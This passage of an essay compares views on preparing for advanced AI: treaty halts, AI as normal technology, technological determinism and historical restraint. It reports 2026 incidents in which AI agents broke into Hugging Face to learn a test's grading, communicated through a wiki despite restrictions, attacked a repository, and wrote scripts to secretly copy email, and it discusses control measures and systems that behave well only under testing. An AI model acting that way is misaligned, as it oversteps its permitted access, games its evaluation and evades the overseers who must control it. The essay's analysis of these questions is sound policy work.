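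The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to a worldwide shutdown, its Plan S, largely because agreements break down over time. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports the project's estimate that the Plan A deal has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If a halt broke down at the same constant rate, its chance of lasting thirty years intact would be 0.52³, or about 14%. But the estimate is for Plan A rather than a halt, and the rate might not be constant. It might fall after the first few years if countries came to trust each other more, or rise as hidden projects had longer to make progress.

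Kokotajlo describes how a secret project could succeed. In his scenario, it is 2040 and talks about restarting AI development have gone nowhere. The project has 100,000 chips, has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient, and is a few years from automating AI research. It would gain little under Plan A, because the rest of the world would have so much computing power, but under a halt it might gain a decisive lead. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders who suspected such a project might consider leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

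Some defenders of a long halt would destroy much of the world's stock of AI chips, the factories that make them and the equipment needed to build new factories. In the discussion of Plan A, one of them estimates that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive a failed agreement. He also thinks that hidden chips would mostly wear out after about five years and that spies would probably find a secret project using them. Kokotajlo replies that this approach might be as good as Plan A or better, but he isn't sure. MIRI's proposed treaty would keep existing chips so that people could go on using current AI, though the team admits that this would let a cheating country move faster.

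Destroying chips would not help against a new algorithm that needed very few of them. Another participant therefore wants to stop researchers from sharing discoveries with one another. A member of the AI Futures Project objects that this would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

The two sides also disagree about what people would do with the extra decades. One defender of a long halt hopes to raise human intelligence, perhaps through genetic engineering, so that wiser people can decide what to do about AI. He imagines everyone gaining three standard deviations, or about 45 IQ points. Kokotajlo thinks a change that large would take at least forty years and probably more than sixty. He also doubts that cleverer people would be more cautious, since many of those now racing to build superintelligence are very clever.

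Institutions might also improve. The defender who would destroy the chip factories hopes that by 2126 the great powers will be as friendly as France and Germany have become since 1926. But that century included the Second World War, and a halt would have to survive anything comparable.

The length of halt worth attempting depends mostly on how hard alignment is. The defender who hopes for wiser people says humanity may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. If so, Plan A's few years of work by human-level AI would achieve very little. But if ten years of careful work would be enough, a fifty-year halt would add forty years in which the agreement could fail, and would delay any benefits AI could bring.

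### Common ground with Plan A, and the break with it

MIRI and the AI Futures Project think that governments can still change the outcome, that the United States and China have to act together, and that chips are the easiest thing to control. Kokotajlo and his Plan A co-author Thomas Larsen commented on drafts of MIRI's treaty, though this does not mean they endorse it.

A government could not simply combine Plan A with MIRI's plan, because they conflict over how to use AI in the meantime and what research to share. Plan A relies on genius-level AI to work on alignment, but MIRI would stop well before AI reached that level because it doubts that anyone could trust the results. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that Plan A also makes developers publish their architectures and training methods. MIRI's treaty would prohibit sharing some of the same research.

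MIRI also disagrees with many others who work on AI safety about how to win support. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes "incrementalists", who keep their public message moderate so that industry and government will go on listening to them. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language and might turn against AI if someone made the case bluntly.

MIRI does not expect countries to adopt the whole treaty at once. It suggests that the United States and China start by tracking their chips, promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and developing ways to verify limits on training. Later they would warn each other before major training runs. Plan A requires most of the same groundwork, so governments could begin without deciding how long to delay superintelligence.

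## The view that ordinary adaptation is enough

Plan A and MIRI's treaty both assume that ordinary institutions could not cope with superintelligence, so governments must delay it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that institutions can cope with the AI that people are likely to build, and that emergency restrictions would themselves do damage.

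They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word does not mean minor. Narayanan expects AI to change mental work as deeply as earlier machines changed physical work, but over decades. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Yascha Mounk objected to him that anything on the scale of electricity still feels fairly abnormal. The label matters less than the claim that people will have time to notice what goes wrong and fix it.

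### Invention, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new AI methods, such as large language models, from turning them into products and from adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. A new method can appear suddenly, but products take longer and adoption usually takes longest. A jump in what AI can do therefore doesn't produce an equal jump in its effects.

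Proponents of this view cite the electric motor as their main precedent. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners found that electric power alone brought few savings. The gains came when they redesigned their buildings around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

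Narayanan and Kapoor see the same lag in generative AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The researchers who collected these figures estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that people were about 25% more productive while using it (0.5% × 25% = 0.125%). Use has probably grown a good deal since then, but people can try a tool without their businesses reorganising around it.

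Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about fifty uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods are harder to check. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a maker of hospital software, did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been "predicting" infections that someone had already spotted.

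Practice in the real world is slow too. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because nobody could safely put thousands of unproven cars on the road. Much of the knowledge within a company is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn each workplace separately.

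This evidence is good for hospitals, courts and roads but much weaker for AI research, where a program can often test its own work, a failed experiment harms nobody outside the lab, and the developer needs no customer's permission to use its latest model. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in 2025 that their argument would hold even if methods improved without limit, because they thought both benefits and risks came mainly from deployment. They also expected AI to take over AI development gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins.

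### Keeping control by familiar means

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of "superintelligence" is incoherent. They focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people owe mostly to technology. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate. By the same reasoning, people who work with AI will share in whatever abilities it gains.

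Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing. But to take control from people, a capable system would also have to acquire power and then use it against them. While alignment researchers concentrate on how a powerful system would behave, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from becoming powerful, using methods that engineers already know. Auditors can test a system before a company uses it, a monitor can alert a person when the system behaves oddly, and a circuit breaker can stop it at a fixed limit. Under the security rule of "least privilege", a program that schedules meetings never gets access to the payroll.

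They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that the systems have done it. They do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon start approving actions without reviewing them.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this view to the story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips. In their example, a robot's owner asks it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, the owner will shut it down long before anyone trusts a similar machine with a factory. A system that behaves well only during tests is harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to look for deception. MIRI expects that approach to fail against a system much cleverer than its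 testers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to reward careful companies, with regulators filling the gaps. Waymo tested its self-driving cars cautiously and now leads the industry, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence. They concede that this has worked less well for social media. Investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty car, but researchers still dispute how much harm a recommendation algorithm does, and regulators have been slow to act.

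Two limits of the argument matter for the worst outcomes. It leaves out military AI, which is how the systems in the race ending of *AI 2027* gain control of weapons. It also relies on a prediction that AI will not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If that prediction is wrong, a system could persuade the people who supervise it to do so.

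### Resilience before restriction

A common way to try to prevent misuse is to build models that refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can stop only casual offenders, because harm depends on context that the model lacks. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the thief whether or not a model wrote the email. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor would fight bioterrorism mainly by controlling dangerous materials and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

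These are forms of resilience, and Narayanan and Kapoor contrast them with nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI through measures such as licences for developers, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. They argue that such limits would make the world more fragile, because everyone would depend on a few models and a flaw in one would affect every product built on it. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly for a similar reason, since so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. The limits would also mean that fewer outside researchers could study the models, and defenders could lose access to tools that criminals might still build for themselves. Barak shares part of this worry, since restrictions would also give the few who are approved an advantage over everyone else.

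People who hold this view think a policy meant to guard against superintelligence could bring it closer. For example, a developer might let its AI read a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious. If developers did this across many products, AI systems would gain more access to private data and more authority to make decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing restrictions on estimates of the chance of extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but nobody has similar records for AI takeover. They call the risk speculative, meaning that it might be zero and that research could show this. An asteroid called YR4 posed a similar risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. Because of this uncertainty, Narayanan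 and Kapoor favour policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove false.

The rule is sensible, but it does not clearly favour their side. They admit that some of their proposals, such as promoting open-weight models, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one were possible. A government can usually repeal a licensing law, but it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

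In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers justified keeping some products off the market. They reserve the word "extraordinary" for measures that act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burden people who did not cause them, or bypass normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it should be.

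They cite encryption as a warning. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The episode shows that officials can mistake an essential technology for a weapon, but not that they are making the same mistake with AI.

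Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that makes nuclear weapons possible to control. In Plan A and MIRI's treaty, advanced chips fill that role. But Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If restrictions provide only a few months' delay, they say, governments should use that time to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids, which are poorly defended against cyberattack.

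Governments have mostly failed to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation is that it requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local bodies to improve their defences, whereas a president can restrict a handful of companies with a single order. They see this as a reason to repair ordinary government, but it is also a serious problem for their view, because adaptation depends on institutions they describe as slow and underpowered.

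### How they answered the events of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how the test was graded. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity in its own systems until the 19th, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026). In other incidents, agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions on doing so, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code.

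Safety researchers mostly blamed the attack on poor alignment, while security professionals blamed careless companies. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, lean towards the security professionals. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the attack and that OpenAI had not applied them properly. But they do not think old security methods will be enough for more capable agents. They call for new research on control, easy-to-use tools, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They expect extra money to achieve more if spent on control than on alignment, and want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

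They also list what they got wrong in 2025. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underrated how unevenly AI's abilities grow, so they did not foresee how quickly AI would improve at cyberattacks.

The mistake about development and testing damages their original argument most. If the main dangers came from widespread use, slow adoption would protect people from them. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers, and an AI can speed up its developer's research without having any. The failure to take precautions also weakens the claim that businesses will avoid poorly controlled AI because it is too unreliable to be profitable.

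Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents also support their claim that dangerous behavior will be visible while it is still weak enough to correct. The agents were bad at hiding what they did, caused limited damage and provoked a fierce public reaction. MIRI thinks such early clumsiness is falsely reassuring. The incidents cannot settle this dispute, because both sides expected early failures to be visible. A better test would be whether companies, after strengthening their controls, catch the next, more capable agents just as easily.

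Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", that bears on whether AI can soon speed up its own development without limit. The essay draws on two case studies. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents did all the engineering on research questions whose answers were still unpublished, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and engineering is a large part of AI research. METR's estimate that the speed of benchmark progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled suggests that agents can accelerate research well before they can direct it.

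### The case that talk of catastrophe serves the companies

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, job losses, surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than a takeover. Other critics go further and object to talk of catastrophe itself. The best known are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In 2023 they and two colleagues answered an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They argued that the harms worth regulating were already present, including exploited workers, the mass taking of people's data, large volumes of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wrote that people and companies cause these harms, so the law should hold them responsible.

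On this view, a company benefits when its staff warn that its product could end the world, because the warning also advertises the product's power. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) applies this argument to the alarm that followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September. Interviewers treated people from the industry, whether enthusiastic or terrified, as the natural experts and outside critics as mere sceptics. Bender complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

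The charge of self-interest does not show that the warnings are false. Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down the industry's most valuable projects, so they are unlikely to be trying to promote them. The critics have a stronger case when they can point to a specific benefit. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) identifies one in the investigations of the Hugging Face attack by the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general. If investigators concentrate on what a "rogue" agent did and neglect how managers designed and supervised the test, they risk preparing the company's defence for it.

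A separate claim is that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its current harms or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were.

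Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about present harms than existential ones. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed capacity for worry, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms.

But people can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, while a foundation that funds one project has less money for another, and a legislature has limited time in session. The experiments measured what people said after reading a few headlines, so they cannot show whether years of such coverage have changed which research gets money, which bills pass or which experts journalists call. Answering those questions would require records of grants, hearings and legislation.

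### Whether there would be time to adapt

People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept much of this history and still reject the conclusion. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, they point out that trial and error works only when people have time and can undo their mistakes. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices collapsed within minutes, probably in part because of automated trading, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers. They could do so because the damage was limited and another crisis did not follow immediately. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November 2026 that the year's losses of control had so far happened in cyberspace but could easily happen in financial markets, according to Hindustan Times.

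The number of chances to correct an error is roughly the time available divided by the time each correction takes. Suppose a government needs five years to notice a harm, study it and make a rule that works. It could do this eight times over the forty years that electrification took to pay off. If a similar change took four years, as it would if a century's progress happened in a decade, the scenario MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, the government would not finish even one correction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that societies have had more than a century to develop safety standards for transport, and that in the early decades few people thought car makers were responsible for safety.

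People also have to understand a failure before they can fix it. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected that training meant to make models resist malicious instructions had caused the behaviour, but it was not sure.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits constrain its progress, and that control without alignment is enough. It also rejects the idea that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* makes a related point against Pinker, a psychologist who also objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity. Alexander writes that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3,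 and that if the trend continues, some later model will surpass people by any definition. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects progress to stop, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that, so they could accept it and still ask how the later model would gain power.

The disagreement therefore depends on how much an AI could do before the wider world adopts it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers do not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, and that dangers can arise inside a developer's own tests. Their historical precedents are a good guide if neither kind of danger can become irreversible within a few years, but if either can, slow adoption elsewhere would leave most people unprepared for it.

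### What both sides would do now

Kapoor and Narayanan say they agree with those who consider AI abnormal on transparency rules for AI companies, outside audits, and safe harbours. A safe harbour is a legal promise that a company will not sue or ban researchers who probe its models in good faith for dangerous flaws. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete US federal action on any of the three.

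Supporters of both views could agree on several other measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which recommends protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report harmful incidents, building early-warning systems and hiring more technical experts into government. MIRI's treaty would also protect whistleblowers, and Plan A would need regulators who understand the technology. Both sides can also support DNA screening and better cyber defences, which would reduce the damage from an attack by a criminal, a foreign state or an AI acting on its own.

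They disagree about open-weight models and about how much authority to give a central regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to promote competition and wide access, but cautiously, and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. One sign they would watch for is rapid adoption in work where errors have serious consequences, because regulators might then act too late.

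## The view that the course of AI is already fixed

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to shape AI through ordinary law and business. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, think people have far less say. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the barriers only delay the water. They argue that companies will build AI that replaces human workers completely, because it will be much more useful than AI that merely assists them. In their view, the only real choice is whether to speed this up or wait for someone else to do it.

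### The evidence from invention

Every invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. Barnett and colleagues call these dependencies a "tech tree", a term from strategy games, and argue that people discover this tree rather than design it. Once the earlier steps are in place, they say, someone soon takes the next one.

Supporters of this view cite inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought this pattern was normal in science and that discoveries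 made only once needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues add the recent example of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They estimate that enough computing power to train it first became available around 2020.

Their other evidence comes from civilisations that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, money, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which different societies will all find.

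The double inventions are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had never been born, people would probably have had telephones at about the same time. But the double inventions are much weaker evidence about whether a society could refuse a technology, because nobody was trying to stop the telephone. The historical record also consists of things that somebody invented, so we can learn little from it about possible technologies that everyone neglected.

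In *Technocalvinism*, a reply from October 2025, Luke Drago points out that the Aztecs are an awkward example. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals that could pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed the carts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. He also cites a Greek device from the second century BC that calculated the movements of the heavens. Nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century.

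These cases count against the claim that invention and use follow quickly, but the wheel did eventually reach Mexico. Drago replies that a theory is unfalsifiable if its defenders can always say that more time is needed. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil had made the same complaint about MIRI's predictions of doom. Even if the theory is true over a thousand years, it gives a government little guidance on what to do in the next ten.

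### Arrival, timing and consequences

Someone can believe that a technology will certainly arrive without believing that its date or effects are fixed. Barnett and colleagues argue at length only that arrival is certain. They concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They end with an advertisement for software engineers who want to help "accelerate the inevitable", which implies that the date can change.

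They say still less about consequences. They expect great wealth, cures for disease and much longer lives, and they think these benefits will probably far outweigh the drawbacks. But Barnett had earlier estimated the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to live on at about one in three within twenty years, and two in three within a hundred. In another post, Mechanize answers that most people would still live well because rich countries already redistribute a great deal of income. That may be right, but voters and legislatures decide how much to redistribute, so the outcome would depend on politics as well as technology.

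Certainty about arrival actually strengthens the case for most kinds of preparation. Suppose that preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points if advanced AI is built, and would be useless otherwise. The reduction in overall risk is

chance that advanced AI arrives × 10 points

Suppose preparation would lower the risk of a bad outcome by ten percentage points if advanced AI arrives. It then lowers the overall risk by five points if the chance of arrival is 50%, and by the full ten if arrival is certain. So a person who thinks advanced AI is inevitable has twice as much reason to prepare as someone who gives it a 50% chance, provided they agree about how much preparation would help.

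The belief that advanced AI is certain to arrive conflicts with a permanent ban, but neither of the two large plans for delay is permanent. Plan A would allow superintelligence around 2040, and MIRI would lift its halt once researchers had solved alignment. Both plans depend on timing, the point on which Barnett and colleagues have conceded the most.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a blog post by someone who also leans towards technological determinism, explains why timing and method can matter even when the outcome is fixed. The blogger argues that Britain was bound to lose its empire because it was too small to keep paying for it. But Canada and Australia gained their independence slowly and peacefully, while India's came with violence that killed hundreds of thousands of people and displaced millions. India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. The comparison is loose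 because these countries differed in many other ways, but it does show that the inevitability of independence would have been a poor reason not to plan for the partition of India.

The blogger thinks that faster progress increases every risk of the transition, because society has less time to plan. But delay also does harm, because children will die of diseases that better technology could have cured, and the blogger wants self-driving cars on the roads sooner. The blogger argues that Mechanize's founders should weigh these harms openly instead of presenting themselves as having no choice.

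Determinism can also lead to a much darker forecast than theirs. The blogger believes that how a society produces things largely shapes how it is governed. Like Kulveit and colleagues, the blogger therefore fears that a government that no longer needs its citizens' work will stop treating them well.

### Whether people can choose which AI to build

Housework illustrates why AI that replaces workers would outcompete AI that assists them, according to Barnett and colleagues. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand factory-made robots could clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to replace workers in almost every job, and they expect any country that rejects this kind of AI to fall far behind.

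Drago accepts that this pressure exists but thinks people can develop an alternative first. His main example is solar power, which was once far too expensive to compete with coal. Governments subsidised it out of concern for the climate, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they sold more, and it can now compete on cost. He hopes that AI built to assist people could improve in the same way, because individuals who want to keep their jobs are a much larger group of customers than companies that want to cut jobs. He suggests specialised scientific systems, and personal models that learn from one person's knowledge and work only for that person.

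He also thinks the opportunity will not last. People can pay for such tools while they have wages, so if too many lose their jobs first, the market for the tools disappears.

Solar power is a partial counterexample to the determinist argument. Barnett and colleagues say that a technology is easy to restrain when a cheap substitute exists, and solar power shows that governments can help create one. But solar panels and coal plants both produce electricity, whereas AI that assists an employee has to compete with AI that saves the employer the whole salary. Adopting solar power also didn't put countries at risk of losing a war, as restraining AI might. Drago admits that he cannot guarantee his approach will work.

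Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing the personal models he recommends. He suspects that Mechanize calls full automation inevitable because it needs to recruit scarce engineers, and asks why anyone should have to work for an outcome that is coming anyway. His objection is weaker than it sounds, because a company can be sure that automation will come without it and still want to profit from it. But engineers who join Mechanize might bring full automation forward, and they would share responsibility for any harm that people could have prevented with more time.

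### How competition selects technologies

Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offered a more careful version of determinism in a 2015 paper. Scholars mostly used the term as an insult. They had studied how particular inventions developed and found that early makers of bicycles and aeroplanes had many competing ideas of what they were building. Dafoe agrees that close study reveals people making choices, but he thinks it is the wrong method for explaining patterns that last for centuries, such as faster transport, taller buildings and greater use of energy.

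His explanation is military and economic competition. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that competition forces people to adopt technologies they could otherwise decline. If one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, its rivals have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Japan, for example, had restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853 to demand trade. Within fifteen years a new government had taken power, and it began copying Western industry and weapons.

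Competition favours whatever helps a group to win, which may not be what makes its members better off. Dafoe gives the example of farming, which spread even though the evidence suggests that the typical person's health and welfare declined after people took it up, and stayed lower for a very long time. If full automation also spreads because it helps groups to compete, its spread won't be evidence that it is good for people, so Barnett and colleagues' optimistic conclusion doesn't follow from the rest of their essay.

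Dafoe's account also suggests that people have some control when a technology gives only a small or slow advantage, or when rivals can trust one another not to use it, because the pressure to adopt it should then be weak. Dafoe wants people to put their effort where such pressure will not simply undo it. He also believes that much depends on a few individuals at critical moments, which is partly why he left the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute he had founded, to advise the leaders of DeepMind.

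### Four technologies that people restrained

Past attempts at restraint are the best available test of how strong this pressure is. The table compares four of them with advanced AI.

| Technology | What people restrained | How long so far | Profit | Military value | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Their spread to more countries, under a treaty in force since 1970 | 56 years | Little | Very high | Mixed: fuel plants are large, but warheads are easy to hide |
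| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Production, under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 | 39 years | Substantial, though firms could sell replacements | Slight | Easy: air samples reveal emissions |
| Human cloning | The birth of cloned people, mostly through national laws | About 30 years since the first cloned sheep | Little | Almost none | Hard: a small clinic could work in secret |
| Nuclear power | New plants in some countries | Decades, with exceptions | Substantial, but other fuels do the same job | Indirect | Very easy |
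| Advanced AI | No treaty limits it yet | – | Very high | Very high | Mixed: big data centres are easy to find, small ones and algorithms are not |

Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the true test, because nothing could replace them. Many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread, which fits the theory. But only nine countries have them today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five might have them during the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Japan and Germany could surely have built their own, but they rely on American protection, which has reduced the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. So the bomb's arrival may have been inevitable, but later decisions still affected how many countries acquired it and whether they used it.

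AI would be harder to give up than nuclear weapons in at least one respect. A government can leave a warhead unused for decades and lose nothing, but it would forgo income by leaving AI unused. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* distinguishes narrow military technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from general-purpose ones, such as electricity and the computer. General-purpose technologies strengthen armed forces broadly but slowly, partly by making the whole economy more productive. If AI follows this pattern, a country that renounced it would give up large economic benefits as well as military ones. It might also have some years to negotiate before it fell dangerously behind, unless AI research sped up as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

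The phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer is the clearest case of worldwide restraint, but Barnett and colleagues do not discuss it. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have ended almost all production of the chemicals it covers. Companies could sell replacements, which made this easier, but they developed them in large part because they faced a possible ban. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The comparison with AI is limited, because no army depended on CFCs and air sampling cannot detect a secret algorithm.

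Barnett and colleagues find human cloning the most difficult case. They call it an apparently genuine counterexample, but say it would take decades or even centuries to bring a country any real advantage. Since people have been able to clone humans for only about one generation, they think the absence of cloning shows little. Their reply is fair. Nobody has verified the birth of a cloned person, even though a secret attempt would be hard to detect. The likely reason is that few people want a clone badly enough, whereas many companies and governments want advanced AI very badly.

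Restraint on nuclear power was national and only partial. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and as construction costs rose, American companies started almost no new reactors for about thirty years, though they kept most existing ones running. France went on building reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023. Barnett and colleagues explain that countries could do without nuclear power because coal, oil and gas were nearly as good. Recent events support this explanation. In 2024, when AI data centres needed more electricity, Microsoft agreed to buy power from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner would restart.

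The failures that Barnett and colleagues cite all involved the spread of information, which people could copy. Catholic monarchs censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American limits on encryption collapsed within about five years as the software spread online. AI algorithms and finished models are also easy to copy, so governments would probably struggle to contain them for long. Advanced chips are much harder to copy, which is why Plan A and MIRI's treaty both start with chips.

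AI combines very high profit, very high military value and difficulty in checking compliance, and none of the four cases has all three. The cases offer some support for the idea that countries could delay advanced AI or agree to limit its use, but very little for the idea that everyone would give it up for good.

### How belief in a race can start one

Whether people feel free to delay a technology also depends on what they think their rivals are doing. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) gives the example of the letter Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. The letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warned that a uranium bomb might soon be possible and hinted that Germany was interested. It helped bring about the Manhattan Project, whose scientists believed they were racing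 Germany. Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb, and Einstein later deeply regretted signing the letter.

The Americans had no way to find this out in 1939, and it would have been reckless to assume that Germany was doing nothing. Their experience is a reason to develop methods of checking on AI projects before any agreement exists, because a government that can see its rival moving slowly has less reason to hurry. It also supports Ngo's worry that writing about an AI race as if it were certain could help to cause one.

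Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, accuses the Mechanize founders of finding clever excuses for doing harm. His better argument is that they treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent. People might learn to act together more deliberately, and a civilisation that did so could choose among technologies. The Montreal Protocol is some evidence for this, since nothing like it existed when smugglers carried machine designs out of Britain. But Kulveit accepts that humanity coordinates poorly now, and he expects a race between people who build tools for cooperation and people who build AI that takes control away from humans. If the second group finishes first, better coordination may come too late to help.

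## How likely experts think each outcome is

Advocates of the four views on preparation disagree widely about the odds of disaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate them. The longest-running survey of AI researchers in general comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Her team collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

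### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, 2,052 of them, about 10%, replied. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

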